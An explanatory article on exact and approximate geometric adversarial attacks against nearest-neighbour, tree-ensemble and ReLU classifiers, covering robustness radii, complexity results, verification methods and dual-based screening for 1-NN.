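# Approximate versus exact search in geometric adversarial attacks on classifiers

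## What does it mean to search for the closest adversarial point region by region?

A classifier is a program that takes a list of numbers as input and returns one label from a fixed set. A digit recogniser, for instance, takes the brightness of 784 pixels and returns a digit from 0 to 9. An adversarial attack searches for a small change to the input that changes the label. Researchers study such attacks for security and because the size of the smallest successful change measures how stable a prediction is.

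Geometric attacks treat the input as a point in space, with one dimension for each number in the input. Several common classifiers divide that space into flat-sided regions and behave simply on each one, in most cases by giving it a single label. When each region has one label, an attack can find the closest point with a different label by measuring the distance from the input to every region with a different label. An exact attack always returns a closest such point if it runs to the end. An approximate attack searches only some of the regions, so it usually finishes sooner but may miss the one containing the closest point.

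### Adversarial points, norms and the robustness radius

In this section, x is the input under attack and f(x) is the label the classifier gives it. An adversarial point is an input near x to which the classifier gives a different label. There is no fixed limit on the distance, but a closer point makes a better attack. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, compare the new label with f(x) rather than with the true label. If they compared it with the true label, a misclassified x would itself be an adversarial point at distance zero. They kept such cases out of their measurements by attacking only inputs that the classifier labelled correctly.

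Measuring distance requires a norm, a rule for the size of a change. Suppose an attack adds 0.3 to one feature of the input and 0.4 to another. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.7. The l2 norm is the straight-line length, √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The l-infinity norm is the largest single change, 0.4. A bound on the l-infinity norm lets an attacker alter every pixel of an image a little, while a bound on the l1 norm limits the total change across all pixels.

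The robustness radius is the distance from x to its closest adversarial point:

ρ(f, x) = min ‖x − z‖ over all points z with f(z) ≠ f(x).

*Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) uses an infimum instead of a minimum. This is more careful because the closest point can lie exactly on a border where the classifier still gives the old label. An attack then has to go slightly past the border, which makes no practical difference to the distance. The adversarial distance is the distance to the adversarial point an attack returns, and it can never be smaller than the radius.

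Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses "white-box" for attacks that assume full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model but may be able to submit inputs and see the answers. A region search is a white-box attack because measuring the distance to a region requires knowing where its sides are. The attacker therefore needs the training points of a nearest-neighbour classifier, the thresholds of a tree, or the weights of a network. Few outside attackers have all this information, but the model's owner does. NIST says the main reason to analyse white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst possible adversary.

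### Upper bounds, lower bounds and where they meet

Every successful attack gives an upper bound on the radius. If a point at distance 0.75 has another label, the radius is at most 0.75, whatever method found the point. A failed attack gives no lower bound. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) points out that an adversarial point may exist even though the attack did not find it.

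A verifier computes a lower bound on the radius, which is a distance within which the label provably stays the same. Jordan and colleagues call a verifier complete if it computes the radius exactly. An incomplete verifier gives only a lower bound, which may be loose. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) also describes a yes-or-no version of the task, deciding whether any adversarial point lies within a given distance ε of the input. A binary search over ε can then close in on the radius, so the two versions are about equally hard.

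An exact method gives equal upper and lower bounds on the radius. It returns an adversarial point at some distance d, so the radius is at most d, and it establishes that no region with another label is closer than d, so the radius is at least d. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) shows this for one-nearest-neighbour classifiers using duality, a standard tool of optimisation that pairs the problem of finding the closest point of a region with a second problem, its dual. Any admissible solution to the original problem is an attack, so it gives an upper bound. Admissible solutions to the duals, one for each region with another label, together give a lower bound. The two bounds are equal when the problems are solved to optimality.

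### How the classifiers cut up space

A convex polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities. It has flat sides and no dents, and it may extend to infinity. Here, a region is a convex polyhedron on which the classifier gives one label or, for ReLU networks, is an affine function (a linear function plus a constant). An adversarial region has a different label from the input under attack.

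**Nearest neighbours.** A k-nearest-neighbour classifier, or k-NN, stores its training points. For a new input it finds the k closest of them and returns the label that most of them carry. With k = 1 the regions are the Voronoi cells of the training points: the cell of a point a contains everything closer to a than to any other training point. To see that the sides are flat, take a second training point b and write out the condition that z is at least as close to a as to b:

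‖z − a‖² ≤ ‖z − b‖², which simplifies to 2(b − a)·z ≤ ‖b‖² − ‖a‖².

The term ‖z‖² appears on both sides and cancels, leaving an inequality that is linear in z. Equality holds on the bisector, the hyperplane of points equally far from a and b. Verma, Mateo-Bernardó and colleagues (2026), in *Random Voronoi Networks*, use the same algebra to rebuild a nearest-neighbour classifier as a neural network, with one unit for each comparison of two training points. They break ties on the bisector by a fixed rule. With n training points, each cell needs at most n − 1 of these linear inequalities.

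The cancellation depends on the classifier using Euclidean distance to find its neighbours, but it does not restrict how the attacker measures the change. Yang and colleagues, for example, reported perturbations in the l-infinity norm.

For larger k, the regions are order-k Voronoi cells, each the set of points that share the same k nearest training points. Those k training points determine the vote, so the label is constant on the cell. A point lies in the cell if each of the k is closer to it than each of the other n − k training points, which gives k(n − k) inequalities. In *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams*, Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2020) call each flat piece of a cell's boundary a facet. Every facet lies on the bisector of two training points, but many bisectors contribute no facet because their two points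 are never tied for kth nearest on the cell's boundary.

At each internal node, a decision tree compares one feature with a threshold and goes left or right until it reaches a leaf, which gives the label. Chen and colleagues find each leaf's region by starting at the root with the whole space and narrowing one interval at every split. The result is a box with one interval for each feature, some of them unbounded. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) also begins by labelling each leaf with its box.

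A tree ensemble, such as a random forest or a gradient-boosted model, runs the input through many trees and adds up the values at the leaves it reaches. The total determines the label. Because the total depends on the leaf reached in every tree, a region corresponds to a leaf tuple, a choice of one leaf from each tree. The region is the overlap of the boxes for those leaves, which is also a box unless it is empty. Chen and colleagues prove that if every two boxes in the tuple overlap, then all of them have a point in common. Convex shapes in general lack this property. For example, three long, thin rectangles lying at angles can cross in pairs and leave a triangular hole in the middle.

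**ReLU networks.** Each hidden unit in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive (the unit is "on") and zero otherwise (the unit is "off"). Once every hidden unit is fixed as on or off, the network only adds and multiplies by constants, so its output scores for an input z have the form Vz + a. The inputs that produce a given on/off pattern satisfy one linear inequality for each hidden unit, so they form a convex polyhedron. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, write out V, a and the inequalities explicitly, and a single pass through the network yields all of them with little extra computation. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) gives a proof for networks of any depth and notes that two neighbouring patterns sometimes compute the same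 linear function, so the area where that function applies can be larger than one pattern's region.

Unlike the other families, networks can have regions that contain more than one label. Take a network with one input z and one hidden unit, h = max(0, z − 1), that returns B when h exceeds 2 and A otherwise. Its two regions meet at z = 1, but the label changes at z = 3, inside the second region. An attack therefore adds one more inequality, which requires some other class to score at least as high as the present class. This cuts the region down to a smaller, possibly empty polyhedron, and the attack repeats the step for each other class.

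### One region is easy, many are not

Suppose a region consists of the points z with Az ≤ b, where each row of A and entry of b encodes one inequality. Finding its closest point to x means solving

minimise ‖z − x‖ subject to Az ≤ b.

In the l2 norm, finding the closest adversarial point in a region is a quadratic program, which minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints. For the l-infinity norm, one adds a variable t, requires −t ≤ z_j − x_j ≤ t for every feature j, and minimises t. For the l1 norm, one uses a separate t_j for each feature and minimises their sum. Both are linear programs. All three problems are convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum, and standard methods solve them in polynomial time. Croce and Hein note that limits on the input, such as pixel values between 0 and 1, only add linear inequalities and leave the type of problem unchanged.

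Finding the closest point in a box requires no solver. Wang and colleagues show that each coordinate can be handled separately. The coordinate x_j stays the same if it already lies in the box's interval, and otherwise moves to the nearer end. For the input (0, 0) and a box that runs from 0.3 to 1 in the first feature and from 0.4 to 1 in the second, the closest point is (0.3, 0.4). This holds in every lp norm, though the distance is 0.7 in l1, 0.5 in l2 and 0.4 in l-infinity.

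For other polyhedra, distances to the hyperplanes that contain the sides can replace the program when x is inside the region. The hyperplane a·z = b lies at distance |b − a·x| / ‖a‖* from x, where ‖·‖* is the dual norm (l2 is its own dual, and l1 and l-infinity are dual to each other). Jordan and colleagues show that the smallest of these distances is the distance from x to the region's boundary. When x is outside the region, the distance to a hyperplane gives only a lower bound on the distance to the region, because the nearest point of the hyperplane may not belong to the region. Wang, Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a Voronoi cell whose closest point is at a corner where several bisectors meet.

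The whole search is then one minimum inside another. Yang and colleagues write it as

min over adversarial regions P of ( min over z in P of ‖x − z‖ ).

Their exact attack finds the closest point in each adversarial region and keeps the closest of these. The regions together cover the whole space, so the closest adversarial point must lie in one of the adversarial regions. They found that the search within each region was quick, and that the running time depended mostly on the search across regions. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier has only one region for each training point, but the number can grow very rapidly with larger k, more trees or bigger networks. Approximate attacks save time by reducing the search across regions.

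### The plane example

An example with three training points in the plane shows why regions must be chosen carefully. The classifier is 1-NN with the l2 norm, and the input is (0, 0). One training point, (0, 1), belongs to the input's own class, and the other two, (1.5, 1) and (0, −2), belong to the other class. The own-class point is nearest, at distance 1, so the input gets that label. The point (1.5, 1) is the nearer of the two other-class points, at distance √3.25 ≈ 1.80, while (0, −2) is at distance 2.

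The distances to their cells are in the opposite order. The points (0, 1) and (1.5, 1) have the same height, so their bisector is the vertical line where the first coordinate is 0.75. The point on that line closest to the input is (0.75, 0). It is 1.25 from (1.5, 1) and about 2.14 from (0, −2), so it belongs to the cell of (1.5, 1), and that cell is 0.75 from the input. The bisector of (0, 1) and (0, −2) is the horizontal line at height −0.5, and the point on it closest to the input is (0, −0.5). That point is 1.5 from (0, −2) and about 2.12 from (1.5, 1), so it belongs to the cell of (0, −2). This cell is 0.5 from the input, so the robustness radius is 0.5.

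Wang, Liu and colleagues give a formula that produces both numbers. For an own-class point a and an other-class point b, with the input on a's side, the distance from x to their bisector is

(‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖²) / (2‖b − a‖).

This gives (3.25 − 1)/(2 × 1.5) = 0.75 for the first cell and (4 − 1)/(2 × 3) = 0.5 for the second. The second cell is closer even though its training point, (0, −2), is slightly farther from the input, so the order of the training points by distance can differ from the order of their cells. This happens here because (0, −2) is twice as far from the own-class point as (1.5, 1) is, and a larger separation between a and b increases the denominator, which brings the bisector closer to the input.

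The direction can also be misleading. The closest point of the first cell, (0.75, 0), is not on the straight line from the input to (1.5, 1). Wang, Liu and colleagues raise the general form of this problem as an objection to attacks that simply move towards training points.

Moving the input by some amount changes its distance to any training point by at most that amount, so the label cannot change until the move reaches half the gap between the nearest other-class distance and the nearest own-class distance. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) contains a version of this bound for learned distance functions. For the same three points, the plain Euclidean bound is (1.80 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.40. Together, this bound and the adversarial point (0.75, 0) show that the radius lies between 0.40 and 0.75. Measuring both cells shows that it is exactly 0.5.

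### The line example

A one-dimensional example shows a further complication that arises when k is greater than 1. A 3-NN classifier has training points on a line at 0 (labeled A), 1 (A), 2 (B), 4.5 (A), 5 (B) and 6.4 (B). The three points nearest to the input 0.5 are 0, 1 and 2. Two of them are labeled A, so the classifier returns A.

| Stretch of the line | Three nearest training points | Their labels | Label of the cell |
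|---|---|---|---|
| up to 2.25 | 0, 1, 2 | A, A, B | A |
| 2.25 to 3 | 1, 2, 4.5 | A, B, A | A |
| 3 to 4.2 | 2, 4.5, 5 | B, A, B | B |
| from 4.2 | 4.5, 5, 6.4 | A, B, B | B |

The set of three nearest points can change only where a member of the set and a point outside it are equally far away, which on a line happens only at their midpoint. The three nearest points are always neighbours in the sorted list, so crossing a border to the right drops the leftmost member and adds the next point on the right. 4.5 replaces 0 at (0 + 4.5)/2 = 2.25, 5 replaces 1 at 3, and 6.4 replaces 2 at 4.2. Sitawarin and colleagues use the general form of this rule, in which neighbouring order-k cells differ by exactly one training point, barring coincidental ties, and the facet between them lies on the bisector of the point that leaves and the point that enters.

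Crossing any other midpoint leaves the set of three nearest points unchanged. At 2.75, the points 1 and 4.5 are equally far away, but both are among the three nearest on either side, so only their order changes. At 2.5, the points 0 and 5 are equally far away, but neither is among the three nearest. Of the fifteen midpoints between pairs of the six training points, three are borders of cells.

To the left of the input, the label never changes because 0, 1 and 2 remain the three nearest points. To the right, the first border is at 2.25, which is 1.75 from the input, but the cell beyond it also has the label A. The label first becomes B at 3, so the robustness radius is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. An attack that stopped at the edge of the input's own cell would have found no adversarial point.

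## How hard is the exact search?

The exact attack of Yang and colleagues solves one convex program for each adversarial region and keeps the closest point it finds. An attacker who wants a particular label can search only the regions with that label. The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of regions, which ranges from a handful to far more than any computer could search.

### Running time and region counts

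Yang and colleagues describe a classifier by two numbers. An (s, m)-decomposition divides the input space into s convex polyhedra, each with at most m linear constraints, so that the classifier gives a single label on each one. If a classifier has such a decomposition, they prove, the exact attack returns a closest adversarial point in time

s · poly(m, d)

when the l1, l2 or l-infinity norm measures the change. Here d is the number of features and poly(m, d) is some polynomial in m and d. The proof counts the programs, of which there are at most s, and bounds their size. In the l-infinity norm each program has d + 1 variables and m + 2d constraints. In the l1 norm it has 2d variables and the same number of constraints. Standard solvers handle both in polynomial time, which means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the program's size.

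The same paper gives values of s and m for the common classifiers:

| Classifier | Regions, at most | Constraints per region, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1-NN with n training points | n | n − 1 |
| k-NN with n training points | n choose k | k(n − k) |
| One tree with L leaves and depth D | L | D |
| T such trees | L^T | TD |

The entry "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k training points out of n. With 10,000 training points, 1-NN has 10,000 regions, while 3-NN has about 1.67 × 10^11 candidate regions with up to 29,991 constraints each. If solving the program for each region took a millisecond, the attack would take ten seconds on 1-NN and about five years on 3-NN. The count can be even larger for tree ensembles. A tree of depth five has at most 32 leaves, so 100 such trees have up to 32^100 (about 3 × 10^150) leaf tuples. Yang and colleagues ran the exact attack only on 1-NN and single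 trees.

Many candidates are empty. In the line example, there are 20 ways to choose three of the six training points, but only four give a cell. For instance, no input has 0, 1 and 6.4 as its three nearest points. A leaf tuple is empty whenever two of its leaves have incompatible conditions, such as a feature below 3 in one tree and above 5 in another. Yang and colleagues found that most leaf tuples were empty in random forests trained on real data. They called searching them all wasteful and left a faster exact algorithm as an open question.

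Empty candidates save the plain attack little work, because it still has to examine each one to find out that it is empty. The share of empty candidates also depends on the dimension. On a line, nearly all are empty. For the three corners of a triangle and k = 2, every pair of corners has a nonempty cell.

### Nearest neighbours and the size of k

For 1-NN with Euclidean distance, the exact attack takes polynomial time because it solves fewer than n programs, each with at most n − 1 constraints. In practice, it can skip most of these programs. The attack also takes polynomial time for any fixed k, because n choose k is at most n^k. But the exponent grows with k, and with 10,000 training points, going from 3-NN to 5-NN raises the number of candidates to about 8.3 × 10^17.

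Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) give strong evidence in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* that no algorithm can avoid this growth in general. They prove that deciding whether an adversarial point lies within a given distance is NP-complete when k is part of the input and not fixed in advance. They call adversarial points "counterfactual explanations", since the smallest change that flips a label also helps to explain it.

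A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in the class NP, which includes many packing, scheduling and logic problems that nobody knows how to solve in polynomial time. It is NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. Barceló and colleagues also prove that the problem they study is W[1]-hard in k. Under a similar assumption, this rules out running times such as 2^k · n³, where k affects the factor multiplying n³ but not the exponent of n.

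Barceló and colleagues base their proof on cliques, which are sets of nodes in a graph that are all joined to one another. Deciding whether a graph has a clique of c nodes is a standard NP-complete problem. They turn each node into a training point of class B, at the same distance α from the input. Two B points are also α apart if their nodes are joined, and farther apart if they are not. They then put c training points of class A at the input (the full proof spreads these out very slightly) and use a (2c − 1)-NN classifier.

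To get the label B, the input has to move until c of the B points are at least as close as the A points. If those c points come from a clique, they are bunched together as tightly as the construction allows, and a move of length

α · √(c / (2(c + 1)))

is enough. If even two of their nodes are not joined, the points are more spread out and the input has to move farther. Take c = 2 and α = 1. Two B points at distance 1 from each other require a move of about 0.58, and two at distance √2 require about 0.71. An algorithm that computed the robustness radius would therefore reveal whether the graph contains a clique of c nodes.

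This construction needs many features, roughly the square of the number of nodes or more, so it does not show that low-dimensional problems are hard, and formally they are not. The n training points have fewer than n² bisectors, which are hyperplanes that cut d-dimensional space into O(n^(2d)) pieces when d is fixed. The number of non-empty cells is therefore polynomial in n for any k. The bound is of little practical use beyond a few dimensions, but it explains why an attack that visits only non-empty cells can be much faster than one that tries every candidate.

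### Tree ensembles and ReLU networks

For tree ensembles, the number of trees, T, has the same role as k. If T is fixed, L^T is polynomial in L, so the exact attack runs in polynomial time. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) proves, by a reduction from 3-SAT, that the problem is NP-hard when T can grow.

A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or not-b or c", in which each variable is true or false. The task is to decide whether some choice of truth values makes every clause true. The reduction gives each variable a feature, which counts as true when its value is above 0.5, and builds one tree for each clause. The tree tests the clause's three features in turn. Exactly one path corresponds to a false clause, and it ends in a leaf with the value −C, where C is the number of clauses. All the other leaves have the value 1.

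Suppose there are 13 clauses. If an input makes them all true, the trees add up to 13. If it makes even one clause false, that clause's tree contributes −13 and the other twelve contribute at most 12, so the total is −1 or lower. The ensemble therefore gives a positive total for some input exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. This means that finding any point with the other label is NP-hard, even with no limit on its distance.

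That is also a reason to be cautious about applying the result to ordinary trained ensembles, where an attacker can usually find a point with another label in the training data and the difficulty is finding the closest one. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that ensembles from common training methods may be much easier than the worst case, and their exact attack, which uses a mixed-integer solver, ran in acceptable time on the models they tried. However, the hardness does not depend on deep trees, because Wang, Zhang and colleagues later extended most of the hardness result to ensembles of stumps, which are trees with a single split.

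ReLU networks have the same problem. A network with N hidden units has up to 2^N on/off patterns, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017, again by a reduction from 3-SAT, that verifying properties of such networks is NP-complete. A single hidden unit is enough to check a clause. If p, q and r are the truth values of its three parts, written as 0 or 1, then

1 − max(0, 1 − p − q − r)

equals 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. Adding up these values gives the number of true clauses, and the rest of the proof deals with inputs that are neither 0 nor 1.

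### The classifier's own distance

The polynomial results for nearest neighbours assume that the classifier finds its neighbours by Euclidean distance. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, worked out what happens with other distances. A nearest-prototype classifier stores a set of labelled points, called prototypes, and returns the label of the closest one. 1-NN is the special case in which the prototypes are the training points. Voráček and Hein treated the distance that the classifier uses and the norm that measures the attack as separate choices, and asked how hard it is to compute the robustness radius when every feature lies between 0 and 1:

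| Classifier's distance | l1 attack | l2 attack | l-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | NP-hard | NP-hard | polynomial |
| l2 | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| l-infinity | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The problems in the l2 row are easy because Euclidean bisectors are hyperplanes, which makes the search within each cell a convex program for all three attack norms.

Under l1 distance, bisectors have bends. For example, (1.5, −1) is at distance 2.5 from both (0, 0) and (2, 1), and (0.5, 1) is at distance 1.5 from both. Their midpoint (1, 0) is at distance 1 from (0, 0) and 2 from (2, 1). So the set of points at least as close to (2, 1) as to (0, 0) contains both ends of a line segment but not its middle. The set is therefore not convex, and finding its closest point is no longer a convex program.

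For l1 distance, the problem is hard even with one prototype per class. Barceló and colleagues show this by a reduction from the knapsack problem of deciding whether items worth at least half the total value fit within a weight limit. Each item becomes a feature. Suppose an item has weight 3, and its feature is 0 in the input, 2.5 in the own-class prototype and 3 in the other-class prototype. Moving the input from 0 to 2.5 brings it closer to both prototypes equally, which gains nothing. Only the last stretch, from 2.5 to 3, brings it closer to the other class's prototype and further from its own, and the length of that stretch encodes the item's value. The attacker therefore has to change the feature by nearly the item's full weight before gaining any of its value, as when packing a knapsack, and the l1 size of the whole change is the total weight.

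Against an l-infinity attack this trade-off disappears, because changing one feature by ε leaves the attacker free to change all the others by ε as well. The attacker does best to move each feature by ε towards its value in the other-class prototype, stopping at that value if it is within ε. Voráček and Hein show that the resulting point is the best choice against all own-class prototypes at once. Finding the smallest ε for which the attack works then takes polynomial time.

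For l-infinity distance, the search is hard when there are many prototypes. With one prototype per class, Voráček and Hein can compute the distance to the border in nearly linear time. With more, an adversarial point must be at least as close to some other-class prototype as to every own-class prototype, so the comparisons are joined by "and". Each comparison works like an "or" over the features, because a large difference in one feature is enough to put an input far from a prototype in the l-infinity norm. A 3-SAT problem has the same form. In their proof, each own-class prototype encodes one clause, and the other-class prototype's cell contains an allowed input only if all the clauses can be true together. Deciding whether the cell is empty is therefore NP-hard, whichever norm measures the attack. The construction places prototypes outside the range of allowed inputs, which is possible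 for learned prototypes but not for training points with features between 0 and 1.

Hard problems of this kind can still be solvable in practice at moderate sizes. Barceló and colleagues prove that the search is also NP-complete for 1-NN on yes-or-no features, where distance is the number of features that differ. Even so, general-purpose solvers found closest adversarial points in under two minutes on data with hundreds of features and thousands of training points. In one example, changing 13 of an image's 784 black-or-white pixels changed its classification from 4 to 9.

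### Tree ensembles built for fast verification

Another response to NP-hardness is to train only models that avoid it. Exact search is easy for a single tree, and *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* gives an algorithm that runs in time linear in the number of nodes. The inputs that reach a node form a box, and each split narrows that box along just one feature, so the algorithm can update the distance to the box in one step.

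Exact search is harder with several trees because an attack on one can interfere with an attack on another. Suppose one tree splits a feature at 10, a second splits it at 12, and an attacker can change the feature by at most 2. If its value is 11, the attacker can cross 10 by going down or 12 by going up, but cannot do both. The general problem is hard because the search must work out which attacks are compatible. A third tree that splits the feature at 17 causes no such conflict with the second, because 12 and 17 are more than 4 apart and no input is within reach of both.

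The paper calls an ensemble large-spread for a budget ε if thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2ε apart. Each feature can then cross the thresholds of at most one tree. Attacks on different trees therefore change different features, so the attacker can combine them. When the trees decide by majority vote, the verifier finds the smallest attack on each tree, sorts the trees by attack size and combines the smallest attacks until they cover a majority of the trees. In the l1 norm the sizes add, in the l2 norm their squares add, and in the l-infinity norm only the largest counts. With T trees and N nodes in total, this takes time on the order of N + T log T.

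The guarantee holds only for budgets below half the smallest gap between thresholds, so repeated checks find the exact robustness radius only if it is below that limit. On the paper's datasets, any two trees from a standard random forest already violated this condition, apparently because trees reuse the same important features and often the same thresholds. Choosing a large-spread subset of a given size from an existing forest is NP-hard, so the training algorithm picks trees greedily and pushes clashing thresholds apart, which reduces accuracy somewhat.

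*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to boosted ensembles, which add up numerical scores. Verification takes linear time against l-infinity attacks, because the attacker can pick the most damaging reachable leaf in every tree without reducing the budget for the others. But it remains NP-hard for the l1 and l2 norms, and for attacks limited by the number of features changed, even when the ensemble is large-spread.

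Majority voting is easier because every tree has one vote, so the attacker can flip the votes that need the smallest perturbations. In a boosted ensemble, a leaf that takes a large perturbation to reach may change the total score a lot, and one that takes a small perturbation only a little, so choosing the best combination within a budget is again a knapsack problem. Calzavara and colleagues prove that the problem is hard using stumps that each test a different feature. The perturbation needed to cross each stump's threshold almost exactly equals the amount that crossing it adds to the score. The attacker can then flip the label only if some of the thresholds add up to exactly the budget, and deciding whether a list of whole numbers has a subset with a given sum is NP-hard.

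They solve these cases with the standard dynamic programming method for knapsack problems, after rounding distances to whole units. Its running time grows with the number of units in the budget, so it is fast when the units are coarse or the attacker can change only a few features. In their experiments, verifying large-spread boosted ensembles was up to about 100 times faster than verifying standard ones with existing verifiers.

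## How can an exact attack skip most regions of a one-nearest-neighbour classifier?

The exact search on a one-nearest-neighbour classifier takes polynomial time without any special training, but it is still slow. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images. About 54,000 of them differ in class from any given input, and the plain attack solves a convex program for each of these. In 2019, Wang and colleagues reported that a commercial solver took 20 seconds on a single program with n = 6,000. Precomputing the Voronoi diagram does not help, because it takes time on the order of n log n + n^⌈d/2⌉, and an MNIST image has d = 784 features.

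For a typical MNIST input, the exact attack solves the optimization programs for only two or three regions. For each of the other regions, it quickly computes a lower bound on the distance from the input, which proves that the region contains no adversarial point closer than the one already found.

### One program for each other-class training point

Let b be a training point from another class and δ the change to the input x. The attack looks for the smallest δ that brings the input at least as close to b as to every own-class training point a:

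minimise ½‖δ‖² subject to ‖x + δ − b‖² ≤ ‖x + δ − a‖² for every own-class a.

The factor ½ and the square simplify the algebra and do not affect which δ is smallest. The term ‖x + δ‖² cancels, as it did for the Voronoi cells, so each constraint is linear:

(b − a)·δ ≥ c_a, where c_a = (‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖²)/2.

If c_a is positive, the input is closer to a than to b and has to cross their bisector. If c_a is negative, the input is already on b's side.

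The program compares b only with training points from the input's own class, so it can allow points outside b's Voronoi cell. In the plane example, the program for (1.5, 1) allows every point whose first coordinate is at least 0.75. One of these is (1, −2), which is in the cell of (0, −2) but still has the other class's label. In general, a point that the program allows is at least as close to b as to any own-class point, so apart from ties it cannot have the input's original label. Conversely, the nearest training point to any adversarial point is from another class, and that training point's program allows the adversarial point. The smallest solution over all the programs is therefore the robustness radius. Voráček and Hein prove that the same argument works for other distances. On MNIST, each program needs about 6,000 constraints instead of 59,999.

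### The dual problem

To get a lower bound on the solution of this program, attach a multiplier λ_a ≥ 0 to each constraint and subtract the weighted constraints from the objective:

L(δ, λ) = ½‖δ‖² − Σ λ_a ((b − a)·δ − c_a).

If δ satisfies every constraint, the subtracted sum is zero or more, so L(δ, λ) is at most ½‖δ‖². The minimum of L over all δ, allowed or not, therefore cannot exceed the optimal value of the program. This minimum is easy to find because it has no constraints. Setting the derivative with respect to δ to zero gives

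δ = Σ λ_a (b − a),

and substituting this into L gives the dual function

D(λ) = Σ λ_a c_a − ½‖Σ λ_a (b − a)‖².

For any non-negative multipliers λ with D(λ) > 0, the input must move at least √(2D(λ)) to satisfy the program for b, even if the multipliers are not optimal. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that maximize D(λ).

The program for (0, −2) in the plane example has a single constraint, with c_a = 1.5 and ‖b − a‖ = 3, so D(λ) = 1.5λ − 4.5λ². Choosing λ = 0.1 gives D = 0.105, so the distance is at least 0.458. The best choice, λ = 1/6, gives D = 0.125 and the exact distance, 0.5. The best multipliers always give the exact distance unless an own-class point coincides with b.

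With one set of multipliers for each other-class point, the smallest of the resulting bounds is a lower bound on the robustness radius.

### The bisector bound

Wang and colleagues get a useful bound in closed form, without solving the dual exactly, by setting all the multipliers except one to zero. The dual function is then λ_a c_a − ½λ_a²‖b − a‖². If c_a is positive, this is largest at λ_a = c_a/‖b − a‖², and the bound on the distance is c_a/‖b − a‖, which is the distance from the input to the bisector of a and b. If c_a is negative, the best multiplier and the bound are both zero.

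Every own-class point gives a valid bound for b, so the attack can use the largest. Taking the smallest result over all other-class points gives

ρ ≥ min over b of ( max over a of max(0, ‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖²) / (2‖b − a‖) ).

The input must cross every bisector that separates it from the training point b before b becomes its nearest neighbour, so it must move at least the distance to the farthest of these bisectors.

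The bound can be too low when the input has to cross several bisectors at once. Suppose the input is (0, 0), the own-class points are (0, 2) and (2, 0), and the other-class point is (2, 2). The bisectors between the other-class point and the own-class points are the lines x = 1 and y = 1. Each is at distance 1 from the input, so the bound is 1. But the adversarial point has to be on or beyond both lines, and the closest such point is (1, 1), which is √2 ≈ 1.41 away.

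The bound was closer to the exact value on real images. For 100 correctly classified MNIST inputs, the bound averaged 1.370 and the exact value averaged 1.491. On Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format, the averages were 1.073 and 1.128.

### Sorting and screening

The attack first sorts the training points from other classes by their distance from the input. Nearer training points usually have nearer regions, so this order tends to produce a close adversarial point early. The attack then goes through the list, keeping track of the distance to the closest adversarial point found so far.

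Before solving the program for a point b, the attack computes the distance from the input to a few of b's bisectors. If any of these distances is greater than the best found so far, the program cannot improve the result and the attack skips it. One distant bisector is enough to rule out b, so the attack doesn't need to check every own-class point, which on MNIST would mean around 324 million pairs (6,000 × 54,000). Wang and colleagues tried different numbers of own-class points and settled on eight for each b.

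With sorting and screening, the attack solved an average of 2.53 programs per MNIST input, out of about 54,000, and took 8.3 seconds. Without sorting, it solved 25.49 programs and took 36.7 seconds, so screening still eliminated more than 99.9% of the programs. If the order were random and the bounds exact, the attack would solve a program only when its distance was smaller than all earlier ones, which happens about 11 times in a random list of 54,000 numbers.

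Screening can also remove single constraints from a program. Suppose the input is on b's side of the bisector between b and an own-class point a, and the bisector is farther away than the length of the best δ. The best δ cannot reach that bisector, so the constraint has no effect and its multiplier is zero. The length of the best δ is unknown before the program is solved, but it is at most ‖x − b‖, because moving the input to b satisfies every constraint. With this bound, the rule removes the constraint for any own-class point more than three times as far from the input as b is, and for some nearer points.

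### Solving the programs that remain

A multiplier can be positive only if the solution lies exactly on the corresponding bisector. Most bisectors do not pass through the solution, so most multipliers are zero. In 100 MNIST programs, an average of 50 multipliers out of 7,613 were positive. (One multiplier for each own-class point would make only about 6,000, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

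Greedy coordinate ascent takes advantage of this by changing one multiplier at a time. It starts with all of them at zero, which corresponds to δ = 0. The derivative of D with respect to λ_a is

c_a − (b − a)·δ,

which is the amount by which the current δ falls short of constraint a. At each step the solver picks the multiplier with the largest derivative, ignoring any change that would make a multiplier negative. It adds the derivative divided by ‖b − a‖² to that multiplier, or sets it to zero if the result would be negative. This is the best value for the multiplier while the others stay fixed.

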